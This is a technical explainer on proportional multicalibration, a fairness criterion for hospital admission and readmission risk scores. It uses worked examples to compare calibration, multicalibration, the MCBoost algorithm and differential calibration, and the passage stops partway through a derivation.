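# Proportional multicalibration for fair admission and readmission risk prediction

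## Risk scores, calibration and overlapping patient groups

Proportional multicalibration is a fairness criterion for medical risk scores. A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of a patient's probability of some outcome. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) proposed the criterion in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration* for predicting which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The criterion limits how far the scores may differ from the actual frequency of the outcome in each of many overlapping groups of patients, such as women, Black patients and Black women. It measures the error as a percentage of each group's own risk. The same problem arises when hospitals predict which patients will return after discharge.

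### Two predictions and the people who act on them

The admission score is calculated at triage, the short assessment a nurse makes soon after a patient reaches the emergency department. The model uses what the hospital knows by then, such as age, vital signs, the main complaint and earlier stays, to estimate the probability that the visit will end in admission. The doctor may not decide for hours, and inpatient beds are scarce. Patients who need a bed when none is free stay in the emergency department, often in a hallway, which hospitals call boarding. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, advises a limit of four hours, but *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* (2025) mentions cases longer than 24 hours. According to *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues,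 2025), staff who use a score to spot a probable admission early can start arranging a bed before the formal decision.

Triage nurses can also predict admissions without a model. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) had nurses at six New York hospitals record a yes-or-no prediction for 46,912 visits and compared their answers with a model's. The nurses identified 64.8% of the admissions, while the model identified 70.8% when it flagged every patient with a score of at least 0.30. Of the patients the model flagged, 60.6% were admitted, compared with 52.2% of those the nurses picked. If staff had reserved a bed for every patient the model flagged, they would have held about four in ten of those beds for people who went home. Nover and colleagues point out that this over-prediction harms patients who have already been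 admitted, because they keep waiting in the emergency department while a bed stands empty.

Patients whose risk of admission is under-predicted wait longer for a bed. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) estimate that, of about 31 daily admissions across two Montreal hospitals, their model would miss about 9 with a cut-off of 0.50 and about 17 with a stricter cut-off of 0.70. They regard these misses as lost chances to prepare a bed and not as a safety risk, because a physician still examines every patient. Lett and colleagues, by contrast, chose one of their fairness targets on the assumption that a false discharge can do more harm than a false admission. The two views probably fit different uses of the score. A miss means a longer wait if the score is used only to reserve beds, but it could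 become a clinical error if a physician relies on a low score when deciding whom to send home. The length of the wait also matters. The meta-analysis *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* (2026) found no significant rise in hospital deaths for boarding of up to six hours, and a higher estimate for longer waits.

A readmission score estimates, at discharge, the probability that a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Its users are mostly discharge-planning nurses and case managers, who cannot give every patient the full follow-up. US hospitals also have a financial reason to choose well who gets it, because the federal Medicare programme has penalised excessive readmission rates since 2012 (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*). Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk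 Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, describe how a Taiwanese hospital might use such a score, though it has not yet done so. Patients scoring below about 0.13 would get standard education and routine follow-up, those between that and 0.30 would get a nurse's call and a check of their medicines, and those above 0.30 would get at least a case manager's review.

*Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in British Columbia that used a simpler score, the LACE index, together with age to determine who was eligible for a nurse's call 48 hours after discharge. The index assigns points for length of stay, acuity, comorbidities and earlier emergency visits. In 40% of the completed calls, the nurse found at least one gap, for instance in the patient's understanding of the discharge instructions. Emergency visits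 in the following week fell by 28%, but readmissions did not fall significantly. A patient whose risk the score underestimates may miss such a call. Overestimating a patient's risk does that patient little harm, but the nurses could take on at most 70 patients a day, so inflated scores for one group leave fewer places for others.

### Calibration in a worked table

The share of a group that has the outcome is its base rate. Base rates can differ a great deal between groups. Lett and colleagues worked with 160,016 visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Their counts give an admission rate of 38.8% for White patients and 13.7% for Black patients, 34.9% for men and 25.5% for women. These rates also depend on which visits the researchers keep. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency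 Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, drew 387,407 visits from the same database under other rules and got 39.7% admitted overall, where Lett and colleagues had 29.5%. (Admission is also a past decision by clinicians and not a direct measure of need, which is a separate difficulty.)

A risk score is calibrated when it matches the observed outcome rate at each score level. For example, about 20% of patients with a score of 0.2 should have the outcome. Few patients share the same score, so analysts divide the scale into intervals, or bins, and compare the average score with the observed outcome rate in each. The example below uses an invented admission score for 1,000 patients, whose scores all fall into four bins.

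| Bin | Patients | Average score | Observed admission rate | Absolute error | Error as a share of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 400 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 25% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.5% |

The top and bottom rows both have an absolute error of two percentage points. That error is negligible for the high-risk patients, but it makes the low-risk patients' score 50% higher than their true rate. Absolute and percentage error are both valid measures, but the third row is worst by absolute error and the first row is worst by percentage error.

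The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average of the bins' absolute errors, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. For this table it is (400 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.02) / 1,000, or 0.029. The ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, and it leaves out errors that cancel within a bin. For example, if the second row has equal numbers of women and men, and a score of 0.15 is too high for the women and too low for the men by the same amount, the row's error is zero.

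### Good ranking, bad probabilities

Papers on clinical prediction tend to report another measure first, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gets 1. The invented score above has an AUROC of about 0.85 if all the patients in a bin share one score.

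Halving every score in the table leaves the order of patients unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but the ECE rises from 0.029 to about 0.11. If the halving affects only one group, the model still ranks patients within that group as well as before, but every probability it gives them is half of what it was.

The Montreal model has an AUROC of 0.86, but Dave and colleagues report that it tends to overestimate the risk of admission at the higher end of the scale. Of the visits that the model scored at 0.5 or more, 49.9% ended in admission. If the model were calibrated, that rate should match the average score for those visits, which is well above 0.5. The likely reason for the gap is that the team gave admissions extra weight in training, because only 17.4% of visits ended in one. This weighting makes a model more sensitive to the rarer outcome, but it also raises the scores.

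The clearest example of a calibration gap between groups comes from a related task. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) compared AUROC and ECE across sex, rural residence and residential instability. AUROCs were nearly equal throughout, but calibration errors often differed by more than 20% between the sexes and between levels of residential instability. The study then applied the standard repair, Platt scaling, which passes all scores through one fitted curve. This improved calibration overall but widened the gaps between groups. That makes sense because a single curve moves every patient with a given score by the same amount, while different groups may need opposite corrections.

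### Groups inside groups

So calibration has to hold within each group, and we have to decide which groups to check. Lett and colleagues call a group marginal if it is defined by a single attribute, such as women or Black patients, and intersectional if it is defined by several, such as Black women. The common practice is to check marginal groups, but this can miss a large failure. Suppose 400 patients all have a score of 0.20, and their admissions are as follows (the numbers are again invented).

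| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| White patients | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

Every total is 20%, so the score is calibrated for women, men, Black patients and White patients, but it is wrong for all four combinations of race and sex. Black women with a score of 0.20 have a true rate of 0.30, so a hospital that reserves beds by score will tend to reserve them too late for these patients. For White women, the score is twice the true rate. The literature calls this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to get the desired totals. A model that fits race and sex separately, without their interaction, can produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

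The obvious remedy, checking calibration for every combination of groups, quickly leaves too few patients in each. American Indian and Alaska Native patients account for 427 of the 160,016 visits in the Boston data. Dividing those visits by gender and then into ten risk bins leaves about twenty per cell. If the true admission rate is 20%, we would expect four admissions in a cell, but could easily see two or six by chance. Any method meant to ensure calibration for many overlapping groups, including multicalibration, from which proportional multicalibration is derived, therefore needs a rule for groups too small to judge.

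### Equal meaning or equal error rates

Measuring fairness also requires first choosing what to equalise. Lett and colleagues distinguish two conditions. *Sufficiency* holds when patients with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. *Separation* holds when, among patients with the same outcome, scores do not depend on group. At any cut-off, the groups then have equal false-negative rates (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag) and equal false-positive rates. Calibration in every group implies sufficiency, but not the reverse. For example, if 30% of patients with a score of 0.2 are admitted in every group, the score is sufficient but miscalibrated.

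Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can almost never meet both conditions, though both seem desirable in a fair score. Their work followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Critics had shown that its errors fell unequally on Black and White defendants, while defenders had shown that it was equally well calibrated for both groups. The theorem combines calibration within each group with a weaker condition than full separation. Under this condition, people with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. A score can meet even these weaker requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

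A little algebra shows why. Write p for a group's base rate, x for the average score of its members who have the outcome and y for the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p·(1 − x) = (1 − p)·y.

Equal treatment in the second sense means that x and y are the same in both groups. If y is above zero, only one value of p solves the equation, so both groups must have the same base rate. If y is zero, x must be 1, which means the model predicts every outcome correctly.

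The Boston admission rates illustrate the size of the conflict. Suppose that a calibrated score averages 0.60 among both White and Black patients who were admitted. With base rates of 38.8% for White patients and 13.7% for Black patients, the equation gives average scores of 0.25 and 0.06, respectively, among those who went home. Closing that gap would mean giving up calibration or creating a gap among admitted patients. Settling for approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all the conditions only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

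Hospitals therefore have to choose between sufficiency and equal error rates based on how staff use the score. Sufficiency is more suitable when a bed manager compares patients by their scores. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if the same score corresponds to different risks in two groups, whoever acts on it has a reason to treat the groups differently. When the score only triggers an alarm at a fixed cut-off, error rates describe more directly what happens to patients. *Fair Machine Learning for Health Care*, a short statement by La Cava's research group, Cava Lab, makes a similar distinction. It pairs fair prioritisation with triage, and error rates with predictions about an individual's treatment. Lett and colleagues left the question open for admission and tested a method for each condition. Multicalibration and proportional multicalibration are both forms of calibration, so neither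 guarantees that a hospital will miss admissions at the same rate in every group.

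## The 2018 proposal: calibration in every listed group

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated in every group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Multicalibration*, along with an algorithm that achieves it. Their motivating example was a bank whose model gives everyone in a poorer group the same low probability of repaying a loan. The model can still have a small total error because it predicts well for the majority, but the bank turns away the members of the group who would have repaid.

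A score can be calibrated for a group as a whole without distinguishing between the patients in it. In the Boston data, 13.7% of visits by Black patients ended in admission. If every Black patient got a score of 0.137, the score would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but a patient with a sprained ankle would get the same score as one with a heart attack. To rule out such a score, calibration also has to hold in smaller groups, such as Black patients who arrive by ambulance.

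The proposal deals only with errors that the modelling introduces. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may also be biased, but they treat the recorded outcomes as correct.

### From one group to a collection

Suppose each patient i has an unknown probability p_i of the outcome, and the model gives that patient a score f_i. For a group S, the simplest requirement is that the average score should match the average probability to within a tolerance α:

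|average of (f_i − p_i) over S| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this accuracy in expectation. A score can pass this test because its errors cancel, with some members of the group scored too high and others too low. Calibration removes most of that freedom by making the comparison separately at each score v, among the members of S who have that score:

|average of (f_i − p_i) over the members of S with f_i = v| ≤ α, for every v.

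A score is α-calibrated on S if this holds for every v after we leave out some part of S, at most a fraction α of it. The definition allows this because only a handful of patients may have a particular score, and we can learn little about them from a small sample. If α is 0.1, the average error at each score can be up to ten percentage points for nine tenths of the group, and there is no limit for the remaining tenth. An α-calibrated score is therefore accurate in expectation to within 2α, because the patients we keep add at most α to the group's average error, and those we leave out add at most another α even if every one of their scores is off by 1.

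A score is (C, α)-multicalibrated for a collection of groups C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. An 80-year-old Black woman may belong to a dozen of these groups, and her single score counts towards calibration in all of them.

The algorithm checks bins of width λ and skips any bin that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. Since there are 1/λ bins, the skipped ones together hold less than α of the group, which is the fraction the definition leaves uncovered. With α and λ both at 0.1, for example, the algorithm skips bins with under 1% of the group, and so misses under 10% of the group in total. In a group with a low base rate, though, the sparse bins will tend to be those with high scores, so the patients without a guarantee may be the sickest in the group.

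There is also a minimum group share γ, and the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least that fraction of the population. Even a γ of 1% would exclude the American Indian and Alaska Native patients in the Boston data, who account for 0.27% of visits. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues leave open how much representation a group needs in practice. (The tolerance, for its part, is the same number of percentage points at every level of risk, so it permits a larger percentage error where risk is low. The 2023 proposal addresses this.)

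### Why someone has to choose the groups

Calibration in every possible group would require almost perfect prediction, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. One possible group consists of all the patients whose true risk is well above their score, and no score can be calibrated on that group unless it has no members. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) makes a similar point about yes-or-no predictions. A critic who may define the group after seeing the mistakes can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

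Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine that, after a model is finished, an auditor examines new outcomes and finds a group that did better than the model predicted. The learning algorithm may have overlooked something about these people, or they may just have been lucky. The researchers propose holding the algorithm responsible for "computationally identifiable" groups, meaning those it could have identified efficiently from the data at hand. A group qualifies if a computation of limited size, such as a small decision tree or a combination of a few yes-or-no attributes, can determine from a person's recorded features whether that person belongs.

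Women over 75 who arrived by ambulance are such a group. Patients who later turned out to need a bed are not, because nothing recorded at triage identifies them. Patients in unstable housing are also excluded if nothing in the hospital's records indicates their housing situation.

The collection can still be very large. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups, because a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. The basic algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the number of patient records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Even so, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration can require more data than calibration on the population as a whole.

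For very large collections, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can replace the list. The algorithm searches the model's errors for a pattern, and any pattern it finds identifies patients whose scores need correcting. It only has to find some rule that is slightly correlated with the errors whenever a rule in the collection is clearly correlated with them. Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning. The paper proves that multicalibration over a collection is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, so there may be no fast method for some collections.

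The 2018 proposal does not determine which groups a hospital should protect. If a hospital lists race and sex but not language, it gets no guarantee of calibration for patients who speak little English, however well the algorithm works.

### The correction algorithm

The algorithm, which later work calls MCBoost, repeats one kind of correction:

1. Start from any set of scores. The original version gives everyone 0.5, but the predictions of a trained model will also do.
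2. Take a listed group and a bin, and find the patients who are in both. Skip the bin if it holds less than αλ of the group.
3. Compare these patients' average score with their observed outcome rate. If the gap is larger than α, add the difference (observed rate minus average score) to each of their scores.
4. Clip the results, so that any score below 0 becomes 0 and any score above 1 becomes 1.
5. Sort the patients into bins again and carry on until no listed group has a bin with a gap above α.

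The original version makes some allowance for noise in the observed rates. It always corrects a gap above α, never corrects one below α/2, and may or may not correct one in between. At the end, it gives all the patients in a bin the same score, the average for that bin.

Corrections have to be repeated because a correction for one group changes the scores of patients who also belong to other groups. The invented example below has four equally large groups of patients, all with an initial score of 0.3. The tolerance is 0.05, the bin width is 0.1, and the list contains only women, men, Black patients and White patients.

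| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Initial score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.020 |
| After correcting women and men | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| After correcting Black and White patients | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Women's average true rate is 0.4, so the first correction raises their scores by 0.1, and the second lowers the men's by the same amount. Women and men are now in different bins, so when the algorithm reaches Black patients, it checks the women, scored 0.4, separately from the men, scored 0.2. Four more corrections give every group its true rate, even though the list included no intersections.

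The example also shows that correcting a group's scores can make them wrong for a subgroup. Black men started with the right score, 0.3, and the correction for men lowered it to 0.2. If the list had contained only women and men, the algorithm would have stopped there. The total error would have halved, but Black men would have been left with the wrong score.

### Why the corrections come to an end

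Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, as measured by the average squared error. Let m be the share of all patients who are in the group and bin under correction, and let δ be the amount added to their scores. Before the correction, their average squared error is the average of (f_i − p_i)². Afterwards it is

average of (f_i + δ − p_i)² = average of (f_i − p_i)² + 2δ · average of (f_i − p_i) + δ².

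The shift δ is the observed rate minus the average score. If the observed rate equals the average true probability, the average of (f_i − p_i) is −δ. The last two terms then add up to −2δ² + δ² = −δ², so the squared error falls by δ² for these patients and by mδ² over all patients. In the example, the correction for women moved half the patients by 0.1, which reduced the squared error by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Clipping never increases the error, because true probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and moving an out-of-range score to the nearest end of that range brings it closer to all of them.

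The observed rate in a real sample will not be exactly right. If sampling error makes it too high by e, the reduction becomes mδ(δ − 2e), so the correction still helps as long as e is less than half the shift.

The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0. Each correction shifts scores by more than α for at least αλ of a group that makes up at least γ of the population. It therefore reduces the squared error by more than α² × αλγ, or α³λγ, so there can be fewer than 1/(α³λγ) corrections. The longer preprint, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), proves a bound of this form, O(1/(α³λγ)), where the O allows for a constant factor. With α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the formula gives 200,000. This is a worst-case limit, and the example needed six corrections. A longer list of groups slows each round of checking but doesn't raise the limit, because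 the formula doesn't include the number of groups.

The same argument explains why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can turn any existing model into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is no worse, apart from a small increase that the final averaging within bins may cause. This distinguishes multicalibration from fairness criteria that sacrifice accuracy for equality between groups.

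All this applies to the population, but a hospital has only a sample. Each correction changes the bins, so what the algorithm estimates next depends on earlier results, whereas the usual statistical guarantees assume that the estimates were chosen in advance. After enough rounds, the algorithm could be correcting for chance patterns in the sample. Using fresh data for each round would solve this but would require many more records. The 2018 algorithm instead checks its current average prediction for a group and bin against the same data, and receives the observed rate only if that average is clearly wrong. Techniques from differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can reveal about any one record, make this reuse safe.

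More recent work suggests stopping the algorithm early as a simpler precaution. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, find a trade-off between calibration and predictive error when the algorithm runs on finite data, and early stopping controls it. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, also conclude from their experiments that early stopping is needed on held-out data. The claim of no loss in accuracy therefore holds as a theorem about the population, but a hospital would have to check it on patients whose records were not used to make the corrections.

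### Multiaccuracy and the MCBoost software

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration because it requires only that scores be accurate on average in every group of the collection. Suppose half of a group's members have a score of 0.1 and half have 0.5, while the true rate is 0.3 for both halves. The scores satisfy multiaccuracy for this group because their average is right, but they violate multicalibration because each half has the wrong score. Multiaccuracy would therefore be a poor guarantee for a bed manager who acts on individual scores.

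It is easier to check because there are no bins to fill. In *Multiaccuracy* (2018), Kim, Ghorbani and Zou used it to correct models whose inner workings they could not see. Their method needs only the model's predictions and a fairly small set of labelled cases. An auditing algorithm looks for groups in which the predictions are biased, and the method corrects those predictions until the algorithm finds no more such groups. They prove that the procedure converges and show that it may improve overall accuracy.

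Ye and Li put the two requirements into one formula. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a score f, their general condition (in its squared-error form) is

|average of h · (f − Y) over all patients| < α, for every h in a chosen class.

If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition expresses multiaccuracy. If h is 1 only for members of the group whose scores are in a particular bin, it expresses multicalibration. This version averages the error over all patients, while the 2018 definition averages it only over those in the group and bin. Suppose 1% of patients are in a given group and bin, and their scores are too high by 0.2 on average. The error is 0.2 under the 2018 definition but 0.002 here. The stopping rule in Ye and Li's algorithm divides the 0.002 by the square root of that 1% share, which gives 0.02. A hospital told that a model is multicalibrated to within 0.05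 needs to know which average the developers used, especially if it is concerned about small groups.

Pfisterer, Kern and colleagues (2021) implemented the procedure in *mcboost*, a package for the statistical language R. It takes a labelled set of auditing data and any model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Users can supply a fixed list of groups or let a learning algorithm look for errors. The package provides two such algorithms, ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small) and decision trees. It also includes tools to limit overfitting to the auditing data.

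Ye and Li's general version of MCBoost does this search in rounds. In each round, the auditor fits candidate corrections to the current errors on one part of the data. The algorithm then measures the candidates on a separate part and applies the one that reveals the worst violation. It stops when the worst violation is small enough. The step size is adjustable, so the algorithm can apply only part of a correction in each round.

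Ye and Li also ran a simulation to see whether an accurate model needs this treatment. The outcome depended on seven variables, including two that represented gender and ethnicity. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but could have a larger bias within groups. Ordinary linear regression makes the errors average zero over the training cases in any group that has its own indicator variable, whereas a random forest has no such constraint. When Ye and Li left the two group variables out of the fitting, the linear model's group biases also grew.

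Haimovich and colleagues study a newer family of methods that needs no list of groups. One of them, MCGrad, is already in use at web scale. These methods add the model's current prediction to its inputs and train a new set of decision trees on the remaining errors. A tree can split on both the prediction and the patient's features, so it can isolate, for instance, older patients with scores around 0.2 whose risk is under-predicted. Developers therefore don't have to guess where the errors are. But the guarantee covers only the groups the trees can express, so a hospital that has promised to protect particular groups would still need to check each one separately.

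### Intersections and single attributes

If a hospital lists every full intersection of race and sex, does it also need to list women, men and each racial group? In principle it does not. Let G be a marginal group such as women, and divide it into intersections I₁ to I_k so that every woman belongs to exactly one. Among the women with a given score, or in a given bin, let w_j be the share who belong to I_j and e_j their average error. The average error for all these women is

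w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_k e_k.

The shares add up to 1, and multicalibration on the intersections keeps every e_j between −α and α, so their weighted average also lies between −α and α. At most a fraction α of each intersection's members are uncovered, so at most a fraction α of all women are uncovered, and the argument applies to the rest. Multicalibration on all the intersections therefore implies multicalibration on the marginal groups, with the same α. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives the corresponding result for demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group.

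The reverse is false. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, the score of 0.20 that all 400 patients shared is multicalibrated on the marginal groups for any α, but it is off by 0.1 in each of the four intersections. With only the marginal groups on its list, MCBoost would make no corrections. It reached the right scores when everyone started at 0.3 only because its first corrections moved women and men into separate bins. If the list contains the intersections and α is 0.05, four corrections fix every score, and each removes 0.25 × 0.01 from the squared error. The hidden errors can also be much larger. If the true rates in the intersections were 0, 1, 1 and 0 and everyone had a score of 0.5, the score would be off by 0.5 in each intersection, but every marginal group would still have an error of zero.

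The proof assumes that every intersection is on the list, but in practice γ removes the small ones. Suppose γ is 5% and a racial group makes up 6% of patients, half of them women. The group is large enough, but its women and its men, at 3% each, are not. A hospital that lists only intersections then has no guarantee for anyone in this group, while a list of single attributes would at least give a guarantee for the group as a whole.

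Larger groups can lose part of their protection in the same way. Suppose women are half of all patients, and five intersectional groups of women, each with 3% of all patients, fall below γ. Together these groups contain 30% of women. If α is 0.05 and the scores in these groups are too high by 0.25, the error for women as a whole can reach 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.11, more than twice α.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) describes the same weakness in fairness criteria generally and recommends monitoring marginal groups and intersections together, partly for the political reason that unfairness to all women would be hard to justify even if most smaller groups were treated fairly. Multicalibration allows such joint monitoring because its groups may overlap. A hospital can list single-attribute groups alongside the intersections, and the only extra computation is a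 few more checks in each round.

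## The 2023 proposal: error as a share of observed risk

Multicalibration permits the same error, in percentage points, at every level of risk. La Cava and colleagues object that this gives low-risk patients weaker protection. Suppose the permitted error, α, is 0.05. Among members of a listed group with a score of 0.9, the true admission rate can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, so the score is wrong by at most 0.05/0.85, or about 6% of the true rate. At a score of 0.3, the true rate can be as low as 0.25, an error of 20%, and at a score of 0.1 it can be as low as 0.05, an error of 100%.

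This affects fairness when base rates differ between groups. Multicalibration gives every group the same tolerance at a given score, but a group with a low base rate has more of its members at low scores, where that tolerance is a larger share of the risk. *Proportional Multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 paper, gives Boston counts in which 10% of visits by Hispanic women and 42% of visits by White men ended in admission. An error of 0.05 is about half the average risk for the Hispanic women and about an eighth for the White men.

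In the preprint, La Cava and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation of 61 groups, whose true outcome rates were 0.20, 0.21 and so on up to 0.80. Everyone in a group received the same score. In one randomly chosen group, the score was exactly 0.1 too high or too low. Each of the other groups had a random error of up to 0.1 in either direction, so the scores were multicalibrated with α at 0.1. Across 1,000 such datasets, with 1,000 patients per group, the error as a share of the true rate tended to be larger in groups with lower rates. An error of 0.1 is 50% of the risk in the lowest group and 12.5% in the highest. In three further scenarios, the absolute error was equal in all groups, fell as the rate rose, or rose with the rate. Only the last avoided larger relative errors in low-risk groups.

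Most of this result is arithmetic, since dividing errors of similar size by a smaller risk gives a larger ratio. The simulation shows how large the disparity becomes if a model's errors are unrelated to risk, but it can't show whether real models' errors behave that way. It also assigns each group a single score, so group and risk level are the same thing, whereas real groups include patients at every level of risk.

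### The definition and the risk floor

Let p be the observed outcome rate among the members of a group who have a score of r. Proportional multicalibration (PMC) with tolerance α requires

|p − r| ≤ α·p

at every score and in every listed group, again after leaving out at most a fraction α of each group. Multicalibration (MC) has α alone on the right-hand side. With α at 0.1, a group whose true rate is 0.1 must have a score between 0.09 and 0.11, and a group whose true rate is 0.5 must have one between 0.45 and 0.55.

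The error is a share of the true rate, so overestimates and underestimates count differently. A score of twice the true rate is off by 100%, but a score of half the true rate is off by only 50%. An underestimate can be off by at most 100%, which happens when the score is 0. A tolerance of 0.5 would accept a score of half the true rate and reject one of twice the true rate, even though underestimates are the errors that leave patients waiting for beds. The asymmetry hardly matters at a tolerance of 0.1 or less.

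As with MC, the practical version uses bins. For each listed group, in every bin that holds at least a fraction αλ of the group, the average outcome and average score of the group's members in that bin must differ by at most α times the average outcome.

Dividing by the observed rate makes the error unreliable when that rate is close to zero. For example, if 20 patients all have a score of 0.1 and a true rate of 0.1, we expect two admissions. If there is only one, the observed rate is 0.05 and the error appears to be 100%. If there are none, the relative error is undefined. One of these two outcomes occurs in 39% of such samples, even though the score equals the true rate.

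La Cava and colleagues therefore set a risk floor, ρ. In the preprint, their algorithm skips any combination of group and bin with an observed rate of ρ or less. Because this rule depends only on outcomes and not on scores, it can skip bins where the model badly overestimated risk. If none of a group's patients in the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 needed admission, the algorithm would skip them, even though the model had put their risk at 30 to 40 percent. A developer could instead keep these bins and hold the tolerance at αρ once the observed rate falls below ρ. With α and ρ both at 0.1, that tolerance is one percentage point.

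### Trust, differential calibration and "pufferfish privacy"

The case for a relative measure depends on what staff learn from using the score. If women with a score of 0.1 need a bed three times as often as men with the same score, a bed manager who notices this has reason to discount the score for men or raise it for women. La Cava and colleagues want a score that staff have no reason to distrust for particular groups.

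They measure this with differential calibration (DC). Under sufficiency, the ratio of two groups' outcome rates at the same score is 1. DC allows the ratio some room on either side:

e^(−ε) ≤ p_i / p_j ≤ e^ε

for every pair of listed groups i and j, at every score. If ε is 0, the score meets sufficiency exactly. If ε is 0.69, which is ln 2, one group's rate can be twice another's.

The form of this condition comes from *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), which applied it to outcomes, such as who gets a loan. That paper's condition was based on the 80% rule in US law, under which a disadvantaged group having less than 0.8 times an advantaged group's chance of a favourable outcome is evidence of adverse impact. The paper replaced the fixed threshold with a sliding scale, ε. If a hospital applied the original condition to its risk scores, all groups would need similar scores.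 La Cava and colleagues reject this for admissions because rates of illness can differ between groups. DC allows these rates to differ because it compares only patients with the same score.

We can estimate how easily a user could discover a disparity. With α = 0.05 and a score of 0.1, MC allows one group a true rate of 0.05 and another a rate of 0.15. By the standard sample-size formula, a study would need about 140 patients from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. PMC allows rates of 0.095 and 0.105 at most, a difference that would take about 14,000 patients from each group to detect. No clinician would notice it from experience. The argument is still theoretical because it concerns what an attentive user could learn. Real users may miss a threefold difference or distrust a score for reasons unrelated to calibration.

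La Cava and colleagues also present the criterion as a kind of privacy, using Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework from *Pufferfish*. In that framework, an expert lists the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets an observer should be unable to tell apart, and the beliefs the observer might start with. A release of information satisfies ε-pufferfish privacy if no possible output changes the odds between two paired secrets by more than a factor of e^ε.

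In DC, the secret is a patient's group, and the observer is a clinician who knows the score and then learns the outcome. Suppose half the patients with a score of 0.1 are women, and the admission rate is 0.15 for these women and 0.05 for the men. When the clinician learns that a patient was admitted, the odds that the patient is a woman rise from even to three to one. If the scores met PMC with α = 0.05, the odds could rise to at most 1.11 to one.

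The guarantee limits only what the outcome adds about group membership once the clinician knows the score, so it amounts to approximate sufficiency, expressed in the vocabulary of privacy research. It has little to do with privacy in the ordinary sense. A bed manager can usually see a patient's sex in the record, and the score alone can reveal a good deal about group membership, because groups with low base rates have more low scores. Preventing the score from revealing membership would mean giving all groups similar scores.

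### How the three criteria limit one another

To see what MC implies for DC, take two groups with the same score r. MC keeps both of their true rates between r − α and r + α, so the ratio of the rates is at most

(r + α)/(r − α).

This fraction grows as r falls, so the lowest score in use determines the guarantee. If r is that lowest score, the model satisfies DC with ε = ln((r + α)/(r − α)). If r is no larger than α, there is no guarantee, because one group's true rate could be zero.

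For PMC, the condition |p − r| ≤ α·p means that r lies between (1 − α)p and (1 + α)p. Solving for p gives

r/(1 + α) ≤ p ≤ r/(1 − α).

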